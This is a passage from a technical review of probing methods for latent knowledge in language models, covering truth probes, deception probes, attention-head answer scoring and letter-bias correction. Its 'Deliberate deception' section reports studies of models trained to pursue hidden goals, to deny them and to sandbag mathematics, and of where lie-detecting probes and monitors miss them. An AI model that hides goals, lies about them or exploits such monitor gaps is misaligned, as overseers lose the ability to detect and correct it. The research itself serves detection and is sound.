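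Marks and Tegmark used negation to rule out text probability as an explanation too. The probability that the 70B model gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for plain statements about Spanish words. For the negated versions the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. They also trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable token. These probes worked on the plain Spanish statements but did worse than chance on some of the sets where probable text tends to be false. A probe that works both on those sets and on sets where probable text tends to be true can't be detecting probability alone.

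These tests are good evidence that association and text probability are not the whole explanation. They can't separate truth from common belief, because every statement in the sets Marks and Tegmark wrote is simple and uncontroversial. The two differ on questions that invite a popular misconception.

A more fundamental problem for CCS is that methods of this kind may find the most salient feature instead of knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites Farquhar and colleagues (2023) for this objection. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as being about sport, and let $c_i$ be 1 if question $i$ has it and 0 if not. A probe with $p(x_i^+)=c_i$ and $p(x_i^-)=1-c_i$ has a loss of zero, although it has nothing to do with the answers. Whether a linear probe can do this depends on the hidden states, but the loss does not favour truth over such a property.

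Marks and Tegmark applied CCS to plain statements paired with their negations, and the resulting probe transferred about as well as the supervised ones. This partly answers Farquhar's objection. But they had written the statements so that little besides truth varied within each dataset, so the result is also consistent with the objection: truth may have been the most prominent feature left.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested CCS on 16 models with pairs of a harmful and a safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They wanted to know whether a probe that accepts one statement also rejects its opposite. For this they define a contradiction index, where $x$ is the safe statement and $\bar x$ the harmful one:

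$$CI=p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+)+p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-)$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and the "No" probabilities are complementary, the index is about 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77. In one dataset the two statements differ only by the word "not", which a control replaces with the meaningless string "ttt". Among the larger models, this replacement changed the index by 0.322 on average, whereas the difference between negated and freely reworded pairs was only 0.073. The probe's consistency therefore depends on the meaning of the negation and not just on the extra word.

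This helps answer the complaint about "not", but it doesn't resolve the objection about prominent features. Harmfulness may itself be the most prominent difference between the statements, and the study doesn't test factual truth. The consistency was also modest. In layers of the larger models that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median index was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

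### Correct answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probes outperformed all three output scores, tested them on a harder task than judging simple statements. They used roughly 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they took the model's standard answer and sampled 1,000 more, and a larger model from another family compared each with the answer in a database. In a manual check, more than 99% of these verdicts were correct.

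For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers then added the database's answer to the candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. For the bus question, the model sampled "Volvo" but never the full answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe scored highest.

Likelihood is a poor explanation for this result. In the training data, the right answer was always the one the model was more likely to produce, so a probe that had learned to track likelihood should rank an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom. The wording of the answers is a more serious concern. Gekhman and colleagues kept only training questions where the model's right answer matched the database exactly, but placed no such restriction on the wrong answers. A probe could have learned to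 favour names in the database's form, which the added answer always has. This can't explain a choice between two equally standard names, but it could have inflated the 9%.

They also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers:

| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's standard answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
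| Most probable sample | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, database answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

The probe raised average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over the standard answer, while choosing the most probable sample raised it by 1.1. A correct answer was among the samples for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe put a correct one first in a little over half of those cases. Gemma gained the least, although it had the largest gap between probe and output in the pairwise measure $K$. A probe can rank many right answers above most wrong ones and still seldom put a right one first. The claim that a model knows who built a particular bus depends on whether a right answer ranks first.

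### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is also wrong, but it draws on a real association that gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

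They collected answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to 12,293 such prompts. To sort the errors, they prevented later tokens from drawing on the name of the subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. For Llama this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained several detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested each on 200 of both. The results below are AUCs, averaged over five random splits:

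| Detector | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention scores | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

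The last-token probe detected unassociated errors very well, but so did the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Someone who tested only on these errors might report an AUC of 0.93 as evidence that the model represents truth, even though page views, which don't depend on the model, come close to that score. Associated errors are a minority of errors overall, but among the most popular subjects they make up 14% of Llama's answers and nearly three in ten of its mistakes, while unassociated errors make up 34% of its answers.

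The results support a weaker conclusion than the one Cheang and colleagues draw. Their sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do, so some overlap in the hidden states is expected. They found the same resemblance when they disturbed the hidden states directly, so sorting alone does not explain it. But on associated errors in Llama, the last-token probe still reached 0.69, while the answer's probability and the subject's popularity did no better than chance. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about correctness beyond recall, though too little to rely on.

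This result has different implications for the study by Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ compares answers to the same question. Familiarity with the subject is therefore the same for every candidate and can't affect the ranking, but the strength of each answer's association with the subject still can. In the bus question, the probe gave "BMW", the answer with the misleading association, a score of only 0.024, but this is a single example. A better test would use many questions where the strongest association leads to a wrong answer. TruthfulQA comes close to this, and Cho, Wu and colleagues found that probes clearly outperformed output measures on it, which is hard to explain by recall alone.

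The detectors in the table are also limited because they assess only the answer the model gave. Gekhman and colleagues point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. For example, a detector's rejection of "Chicago" would not be evidence that the model represents "Honolulu".

### Deliberate deception

When a model makes an ordinary error, it may not represent the truth at all. Deception is a clearer case because researchers can set it up so that the model has the correct information. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* lists that paper among the studies that report high accuracy.

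In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. In the training data, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on the model. Many examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", where "Yes" is honest or false depending on the previous answer. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

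Their linear probe averages the scores of six logistic regressions, each for a different layer. They also train non-linear probes that combine many tokens and layers. At test time, they often add a follow-up question and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

Models from Chinese developers often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, all the probes, including the linear one, had an AUC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. Another language model read and labelled the answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only those it rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The two groups therefore differ in their visible content, so a probe could do well by detecting the official position without detecting that the model represents something else as true.

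A second test handles this problem better. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten, and took that answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a hint pointing to another letter and asked afterwards whether it would have given the same answer without help. The non-linear probes consistently beat the linear one. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the best non-linear probe came close to a perfect AUC, but so did simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible replies.

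The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each of which had learned to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on questions about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. Cooney and colleagues (2026) had created seven of these models and found probes ineffective on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared false denials of a model's real goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. They kept only lies that a monitor had also detected in the model's written reasoning, which probably made the task easier. Their best non-linear probe had an AUC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model that had learned to underperform in mathematics. Because this probe was non-linear, its results don't show that a linear probe would work on the models where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. The model's own reply probabilities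 again did about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

The eighth model recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so. The probe's success on this model depended on how the system prompt described the user. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When it described a free customer, the AUC for the same denials was 75%, and the probe caught only 2% of them at the same false-alarm rate. In training, the model had learned to behave normally with free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character it adopts with them doesn't "believe" it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for the mathematics model, where the AUC rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Both explanations are plausible,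 but they make it hard to say what result would count against the probe, since any missed lie could mean that the model didn't hold the belief at that moment.

If one denial in a thousand were a lie, even a probe that matched the good result would raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it caught. When the probes were used to monitor AI agents for hidden side tasks, the linear probe was nearly as good as the others on most large models, but on Kimi K3 its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the non-linear probes.

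A deception probe also works only if what the model represents conflicts with what it outputs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that difference-of-means probes detected a model that concealed its hostile aim but missed an equally hostile one whose rationalisations showed no such internal conflict. The same limit applies to a model that outputs that Obama was born in Chicago because the two are strongly associated. If no hidden state represents Honolulu as the answer, a probe for knowing falsehoods cannot detect the error.

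## The query-key score: reading an answer from one attention head

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples, and most controls for probes are meant to detect anything else the probe may have learned. This is less of a problem for the query-key score, because the researcher uses the labels only to choose an attention head.

### From two vectors to an answer

Tulchinskii and colleagues define the score of option $i$ in a given head as the dot product $q_N^{\top}k_{t_i}$, where $N$ is the final colon of the prompt and $t_i$ is the line break after the option. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. The score omits the attention formula's rotation for position, which can change the ranking. It also omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which has no effect on the ranking.

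Suppose a head uses vectors of two numbers instead of 128. In the singer question, its query at the colon is (2, 1), and its keys at the line breaks are (0.5, 0.2) for Brandy, (1.5, 0.5) for Madonna, (0, 1) for Garth Brooks and (1, −1) for Whitney Houston. Brandy scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, Madonna scores 3.5, and the other two score 1 each. The head's answer is Madonna because her score is the highest, regardless of which letter the model outputs.

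Suppose that position encoding rotates Madonna's key by 90 degrees anticlockwise relative to the query and leaves the other keys unchanged. Her key becomes (−0.5, 1.5) and her score falls to 0.5, so Brandy now has the highest score, 1.2, although nothing about the singers has changed.

The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. If Whitney Houston's key were (4, −4), she would score 4 and beat Madonna, even though her key's direction matches the query's much less closely. A head whose keys are usually longest at the last option would favour that option on many questions, and leaving out the rotation would not prevent this.

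### Why the line break stands for the option

The line break after an option is a better token to compare than the option's letter, even though the model has to output a letter, because the line break is the first token after the whole option. The "B" in the prompt comes before "Madonna", so its hidden state can't contain anything about her. In a follow-up study, *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues add that punctuation marks and line breaks have no meaning of their own and "collect" the meaning of the text before them.

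Tulchinskii and colleagues tried several tokens to represent each option in Llama 2 7B. The line break and the full stop at the end of the option worked best, and averaging over all the option's tokens worked poorly. The option's letter was almost useless when the prompt contained no worked examples. It did better with five examples, though in different heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues suspect that several types of head select options in different ways.

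*When Models Decide and When They Bind* provides independent evidence from linear probes. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) recorded the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B at the line breaks in 2,365 four-option school science questions. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the option just before the line break was correct. On the remaining questions, the probes did badly in the early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed accurate through the last layer.

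They then applied the same probes, without further training, to 100 very easy questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" In layers 12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of the Qwen model, the correct colour had the highest score every time. A probe could do this by detecting which colour the prompt mentioned. The science questions are better evidence because few of them contain the answer.

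The line break after the last option follows all four options, so Wong and colleagues also probed it to predict which option was right. When they reassigned the letters at random and kept the options in the same order, the probe could still find the right option's position in the middle layers but failed to predict its new letter. At the end of the prompt the pattern was reversed, and the letter became readable in the late layers. So a reading at the line breaks picks up which option is chosen, at a point where the letter isn't yet available.

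This supports using the line break, but it also complicates the idea that a head compares the meaning of the question with the meaning of each option. The hidden state after "Madonna" may already contain a signal that she fits the question. If so, the model made the comparison earlier, and the head's query at the colon only has to match that signal. The signal could indicate only that Madonna fits, not that she fits better than Garth Brooks or Whitney Houston, because the model hadn't processed their names yet. The query-key score is the same whether the head compares the meanings itself or matches an earlier signal.

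### Finding the head

Tulchinskii and colleagues take about 10,000 questions from a dataset and set aside 500 for calibration. They compute the score on those 500 in every head (1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) and count how often each head's answer is right. They then use the most accurate head alone to answer the other 9,500 questions, choosing the one in the lower layer if two heads tie. Calibration on one dataset took two to seven minutes on their hardware.

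Separate test questions are essential because the best head's score on the calibration questions is partly luck. If all 1,024 heads guessed at random among six options, the best would still get about 22% of the calibration questions right, compared with an expected 17%. Sampling error also affects the choice between good heads, because a head with a true accuracy of 60% can easily score anywhere from 56% to 64% on 500 questions. But choosing one head out of 1,024 uses at most ten bits of information from the labels, so it can't memorize the answers to individual questions the way a probe with thousands of adjustable weights might.

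The two options that are never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above", help identify heads that have nothing to do with the task. With only four options, many heads in Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of about 25%. Some of them always chose the same option, usually the last, and adding the two options lowered their accuracy to nearly zero. Others chose almost at random, and their accuracy fell to about 17%. A third group seemed to respond to the question but answered it badly, and its accuracy usually stayed the same. Heads that were accurate with four options were nearly as accurate with six.

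A head that works well with one prompt may do worse with another. Tulchinskii and colleagues selected heads using their plain prompt, then added explicit instructions, such as to think logically and output only the option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original heads did as well as newly selected ones on two datasets. On HellaSwag, which involves picking the best ending for a short description, the original head scored 58.4% and a newly selected one 67.9%. These results only partly support Tulchinskii and colleagues' description of heads as stable across a wide range of prompts.

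#### Calibration on word matching

A different calibration set needs no factual knowledge at all. Tulchinskii and colleagues generated 2,500 questions of the form "Which of the following options corresponds to 'optimal'?", where one option is the same word and three are random words. They then used the best head on real questions. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with no worked examples in the prompt:

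| Dataset | Output answer | Head chosen on word matching | Head chosen on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 51.3 | 57.0 |

Labels that only match a word with itself contain no information about history, medicine or film. When a head chosen with these labels beats the model's output, the advantage therefore can't come from facts in the labels. This separates what the model represents from what the labels supply more cleanly than any supervised probe does. The head kept more than half of the gain on MMLU and CosmosQA, about two fifths on HellaSwag, and almost none on HaluDialogue.

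One reason may be that word matching is too easy to distinguish between good heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 30 heads got at least 98.5% of the English word-matching questions right, and those results don't show which of the 30 is best at choosing the end of a story. Some heads may also only match identical words. In Llama 2 7B, two of the five best heads on word matching were not among the heads that did well on real datasets.

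#### Selection without labels

Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose a way to find heads without any correct answers. For a set $D$ of unlabelled questions with $n$ options each, they compute

$$\text{HeadScore}=\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{N,t_i}\right)\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_i a_{N,t_i}\neq\hat{\imath}\right]\right)$$

The first factor is the average share of the head's attention from the colon that goes to the line breaks after the options. The second is the share of questions in which most of this attention goes to an option other than the usual one, $\hat{\imath}$. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the line breaks, but always mostly on the last option's, scores 0.9 × 0 = 0. A head whose top option varies between questions, but which puts only 2% of its attention on the line breaks, scores at most 0.02.

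Neither factor depends on whether the choices are right. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the line breaks and always picks the correct option. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it picks each letter for a quarter of the questions, and its HeadScore is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. A head that puts the same attention on the line breaks but always picks the longest option also scores 0.45 if the longest options are spread evenly over the letters. This second head would be a false positive, and more unlabelled questions wouldn't expose it.

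The method narrows the search well. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the head it ranked highest on real questions was consistently accurate on all four datasets. In Llama 2 7B, the four most reliable heads were all among the top 20, but so were less reliable ones. A researcher without labels could discard about 98% of that model's 1,024 heads, but would still need some labelled questions to choose safely among the rest.

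### Select-and-copy heads

The query-key score measures how a select-and-copy head selects an option, but not whether the head copies it. As evidence of copying, Tulchinskii and colleagues show attention maps with weight concentrated on the line breaks and the highest weight on the correct option. They also report that zero-ablating such heads often lowers accuracy substantially.

The best heads are mostly in the middle of the network. In Llama 2 7B, most of the robust ones are in layers 12 to 21 of 32. In Qwen2.5 1.5B they are nearer the end, in layers 16 to 22 of 28. This broadly agrees with *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which used a different method. It replaced hidden states and measured the effect on the output, and traced the prediction of the answer letter to the attention heads of a few middle layers.

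Some heads do well on very different material. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 24 of layer 17 was among the top 1% on all four datasets. In Llama 2 7B, seven of the ten best heads on English word matching were also among the ten best in Italian, French and Russian. Heads 20 and 24 of layer 14 in the same model still did well when the list grew to 24 words, while the model's output accuracy fell below chance.

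On the singer question, the two most robust heads in Llama 2 7B are head 24, which picks Madonna ("B"), and head 20, which picks Whitney Houston ("D"). A researcher would therefore record a different internal answer for the same model and prompt depending on which head the calibration set favoured. The score can be highly accurate over thousands of questions and still give an arbitrary answer to any single one. The phrase "the model's internal answer" is also misleading, since each head has its own.

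These heads also may not respond to meaning alone. When Tulchinskii and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with other symbols in the word-matching task, the four best heads of Llama 2 7B became less accurate, though a head in layer 12 remained stable. The best heads of Llama 3 8B were much less sensitive to the change. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) looked for copying heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, by measuring attention to the option labels. Four heads ranked in the top ten for every set of labels, but the strength of their attention varied with the labels. This is a reason to test new labels before describing a head as responding only to content, though it doesn't contradict the Llama 3 result, because the study measured attention to a different token in a different model.

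### Accuracy on four datasets

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested about 30 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on four datasets. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. CosmosQA has questions about short personal stories, such as what is causing the narrator's stress. In HellaSwag, the model picks one of four endings to a description, for instance of a boy mowing a lawn, and in HaluDialogue it picks the most suitable next reply in a conversation. The correct answers are spread evenly over A to D.

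The accuracies below, in percent, are for prompts without worked examples:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B output | Llama 3 8B score | Llama 3.1 8B output | Llama 3.1 8B score | Llama 3 70B output | Llama 3 70B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| CosmosQA | 54.9 | 70.6 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 | 60.9 | 38.8 | 63.4 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
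| HaluDialogue | 46.6 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 67.8 |

The output of the older Llama 2 7B was right on only 21.1% of the HaluDialogue questions, compared with 37.1% for the query-key score. A program that always answered "A" would get 25%, so 21.1% is a poor measure of how well the model follows a conversation. On some questions, the model probably chose one of the two options that are never correct.

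Across ten Llama models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, some of them tuned for chat, the score was more accurate than the model's output in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was largest where the output was poor. In the nine cases where output accuracy was below 40%, the score was between 7.6 and 28.6 points better. In the eight cases where output accuracy was above 70%, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.6. Poor output can result from a failure to follow the answer format as well as from a lack of knowledge.

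The score also did better on permutation accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly both before and after the options are shuffled. For Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, permutation accuracy rose from 15.8% to 50.8%. However, Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the whole procedure after shuffling, including choosing the head, so the two correct answers may come from different heads. The figure therefore measures how robust the procedure is, not how consistent one head is.

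MMLU was the hardest dataset for the method. The score beat the model's output for only five of the ten Llama models, and it was 5.2 points worse for the original 30-billion-parameter Llama model. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU tests general knowledge, while their method relies on how the question and the options relate in meaning. The 30B model's output was right on only 50.4% of the questions, so a strong output can't be the whole reason the score didn't improve on it. Perhaps no single head has access to all the information the output draws on.

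Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest model, was the clearest exception to the general pattern. In several cases without worked examples, its score was less accurate than its output. With explicit instructions, the score reached 57.0% on MMLU and 72.1% on CosmosQA, while the output reached 59.5% and 74.3%. Its output was better than that of the much larger Llama 2 7B, and Tulchinskii and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it heavily on multiple-choice questions. The model still has several heads that do well on all the datasets, so a model can have heads that select answers well without the score being more accurate than the output, if the later layers make full use of the information available.

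The follow-up study by Obozov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and included models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The accuracies, again in percent, were:

| Model | Output, immediate answer | Score, immediate answer | Output after reasoning | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
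| Qwen3 8B | 25.6 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.2 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 37.2 |

The query-key score was far more accurate than the Qwen3 models' outputs when the models had to answer immediately, but the advantage disappeared when they first wrote out their reasoning, in up to 3,000 tokens. Much of the gap for these models therefore seems to exist only because they had to give a letter immediately. The outputs may also be an unusually weak baseline. After reasoning, Qwen3 32B did worse than Qwen3 14B, which suggests that something in the prompt or the answer extraction lowered its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score stayed almost eight points ahead even after reasoning.

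### The same comparison with position encoding

Tulchinskii and colleagues leave out the rotation to reduce the effect of the distance between tokens. Their attention score, which includes the rotation, makes it possible to check how much this matters. It is the weight $a_{N,t_i}$ that a head gives to the line break after an option when the model runs normally.

The attention score also involves softmax, but this doesn't change the ranking, because a question's options share a denominator and the exponential function preserves order. If both scores come from the same head, any difference between their answers is due to the rotation.

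Without worked examples, the accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B attention score | Llama 3.1 8B query-key score | Llama 2 7B attention score | Llama 2 7B query-key score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.7 | 63.4 | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| CosmosQA | 84.2 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| HellaSwag | 59.5 | 63.4 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| HaluDialogue | 56.6 | 57.0 | 31.4 | 37.1 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores are within a point of each other on three datasets. On HellaSwag, the query-key score is 3.9 points more accurate than the attention score, but the attention score is already 20.7 points more accurate than the output. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested this model with one to five worked examples in the prompt. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and number of examples, the query-key score was more accurate in ten, the attention score in nine, and they tied in five.

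The longer options in HellaSwag might explain the query-key score's lead there, because they put more distance between the line breaks and so give the rotation more room to distort the match. But Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this explanation, because its attention score did better than its query-key score on HellaSwag. Its two scores differed by a large amount only on HaluDialogue, where the query-key score was 5.7 points higher. The two scores of Llama 3.1 8B were almost equal on that dataset.

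For these two models, removing the rotation sometimes helps by a few points, but most of the advantage over the output remains without removing it. The calibration may partly explain this, because choosing the most accurate head under the attention score selects one that works well despite the rotation. Comparing two separately chosen heads can't show how much the rotation changes one head's answers. A stricter test would choose a head with one score, then compute the other score for the same head on the same questions.

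Leaving out the rotation also doesn't make the score independent of position. The head computes its query and keys from hidden states that all the layers below produced using rotated attention. Wong and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the option letters along their two main directions of variation. The states clustered by place in the list, with the first option apart from the rest. In the Llama model, this pattern followed the order of the options more than the letters. A key computed from such a hidden state can carry the option's place in the list into the dot product, even without the head's own rotation.

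## How much of the query-key gain comes from answer format and option bias

The query-key score can support a claim of hidden knowledge only if it corrects more of the output's errors than a method that doesn't use such knowledge would. One useful comparison is with the same model given a better prompt, or corrected for its bias toward certain answer letters. If either does as well as the query-key score, the model can output the information, and the original prompt kept it from doing so.

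### Correcting for favourite letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured how strongly models favour particular letters. On 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, the original 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%. When they moved every correct answer to A, the model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. The same model's query-key score did worse than its output on MMLU, so a strong letter preference doesn't guarantee that the score will help.

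A model that often answers "A" may prefer the letter or the first position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, they measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of this model's bias came from the letters. Some other models still had a pronounced preference for certain positions.

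Their correction, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for the letter and a judgement of the option beside it. For question $q$ with the options in order $I$,

$$P(d_i\mid q,I)=\frac{1}{Z_I}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)}\mid q)$$

Here $o_{I(i)}$ is the option beside letter $d_i$, and $Z_I$ makes the probabilities add up to one. PriDe rotates the options so that each of the $n$ options appears once beside each letter. Averaging the logarithms over these $n$ prompts gives

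$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P(d_i\mid q,I)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)+C$$

The term $C$ is the same for every letter because each letter labels each option once, so the softmax of the left-hand side gives the prior for that question. PriDe does this for a small set of questions and averages the results into one prior for the whole dataset (*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, 2026). For each remaining question, PriDe uses only one prompt, divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior, and picks the letter with the largest result.

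*SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives an example with priors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for A to D. If the model's probabilities for a new question are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing them by the priors gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 (the paper misprints the third value as 1.0). In the singer question, this would change the answer from Brandy to Madonna.

PriDe uses neither labels nor hidden states, so anyone who can see the output probabilities can apply it. It can't fix every problem with option letters, because it assumes that a model's bias toward each letter is the same for all questions. This assumption fails for the small Qwen3 model that attached the wrong letter to each verdict.

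### PriDe compared with the query-key score

Tulchinskii and colleagues estimated the prior on 5% of the questions, the same share they used to choose a head. Without worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B output | Llama 3.1 8B PriDe | Llama 3.1 8B score | Llama 2 7B output | Llama 2 7B PriDe | Llama 2 7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 26.7 | 15.5 | 33.6 |
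| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 31.1 | 15.2 | 41.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 37.1 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, PriDe improves accuracy about as much as the query-key score does. On HellaSwag, where the score has its largest gain over the output, PriDe recovers 24.2 of the 24.6 points. On MMLU it recovers 3.4 of 4.4, and on the other two datasets it does slightly better than the score. Averaged over the four datasets, PriDe reaches 67.1% and the score 67.0%. These accuracies are therefore not evidence that the head contains more correct answers than the output probabilities do.

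Tulchinskii and colleagues don't report how far PriDe and the query-key score correct the same errors. They call the methods complementary because PriDe reweights the output while the score is computed from a middle layer, but methods that work at different places can still correct the same errors. On MMLU, the best heads' choices sometimes showed a letter bias similar to the model's, though the heads often differed from one another. Correct answers in the calibration questions are spread equally across the letters, so selecting the most accurate head also tends to exclude heads with strong letter preferences, which partly corrects for bias.

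PriDe rarely helps as much as it did on HellaSwag. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with more than two options, PriDe raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. It made accuracy depend less on which letter held the correct answer, but reordering the options still changed the model's answer on about as many questions. Multiplying each option's probabilities from the original and reversed orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also made the model choose the same wrong option more often, so a more stable answer isn't necessarily a better one. Tulchinskii and colleagues don't compare the query-key score with this method.

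On Llama 2 7B, PriDe is less accurate than the model's output on every dataset, and its accuracy is sometimes below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. A likely cause is the two options that are never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above". PriDe's derivation requires every option to appear beside every letter, but Tulchinskii and colleagues left these two in place when they shuffled options for permutation accuracy. If they did the same for PriDe, the estimated prior for each of those two letters also includes the usually low probability of the option beside it. Dividing by that prior cancels the low probability that should have kept PriDe from choosing the option. PriDe's 3.0% accuracy on HaluDialogue suggests that it chose one of these two options on most questions.

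The query-key score's lead of 15 to 34 points over PriDe on this model is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Its lead of 6.5 to 16 points over the model's output still needs an explanation.

### Examples, instructions and cloze prompts

Worked examples show the model what an answer should look like. With five in the prompt, the accuracies became:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B output | Llama 3.1 8B PriDe | Llama 3.1 8B score | Llama 2 7B output | Llama 2 7B PriDe | Llama 2 7B score |
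|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
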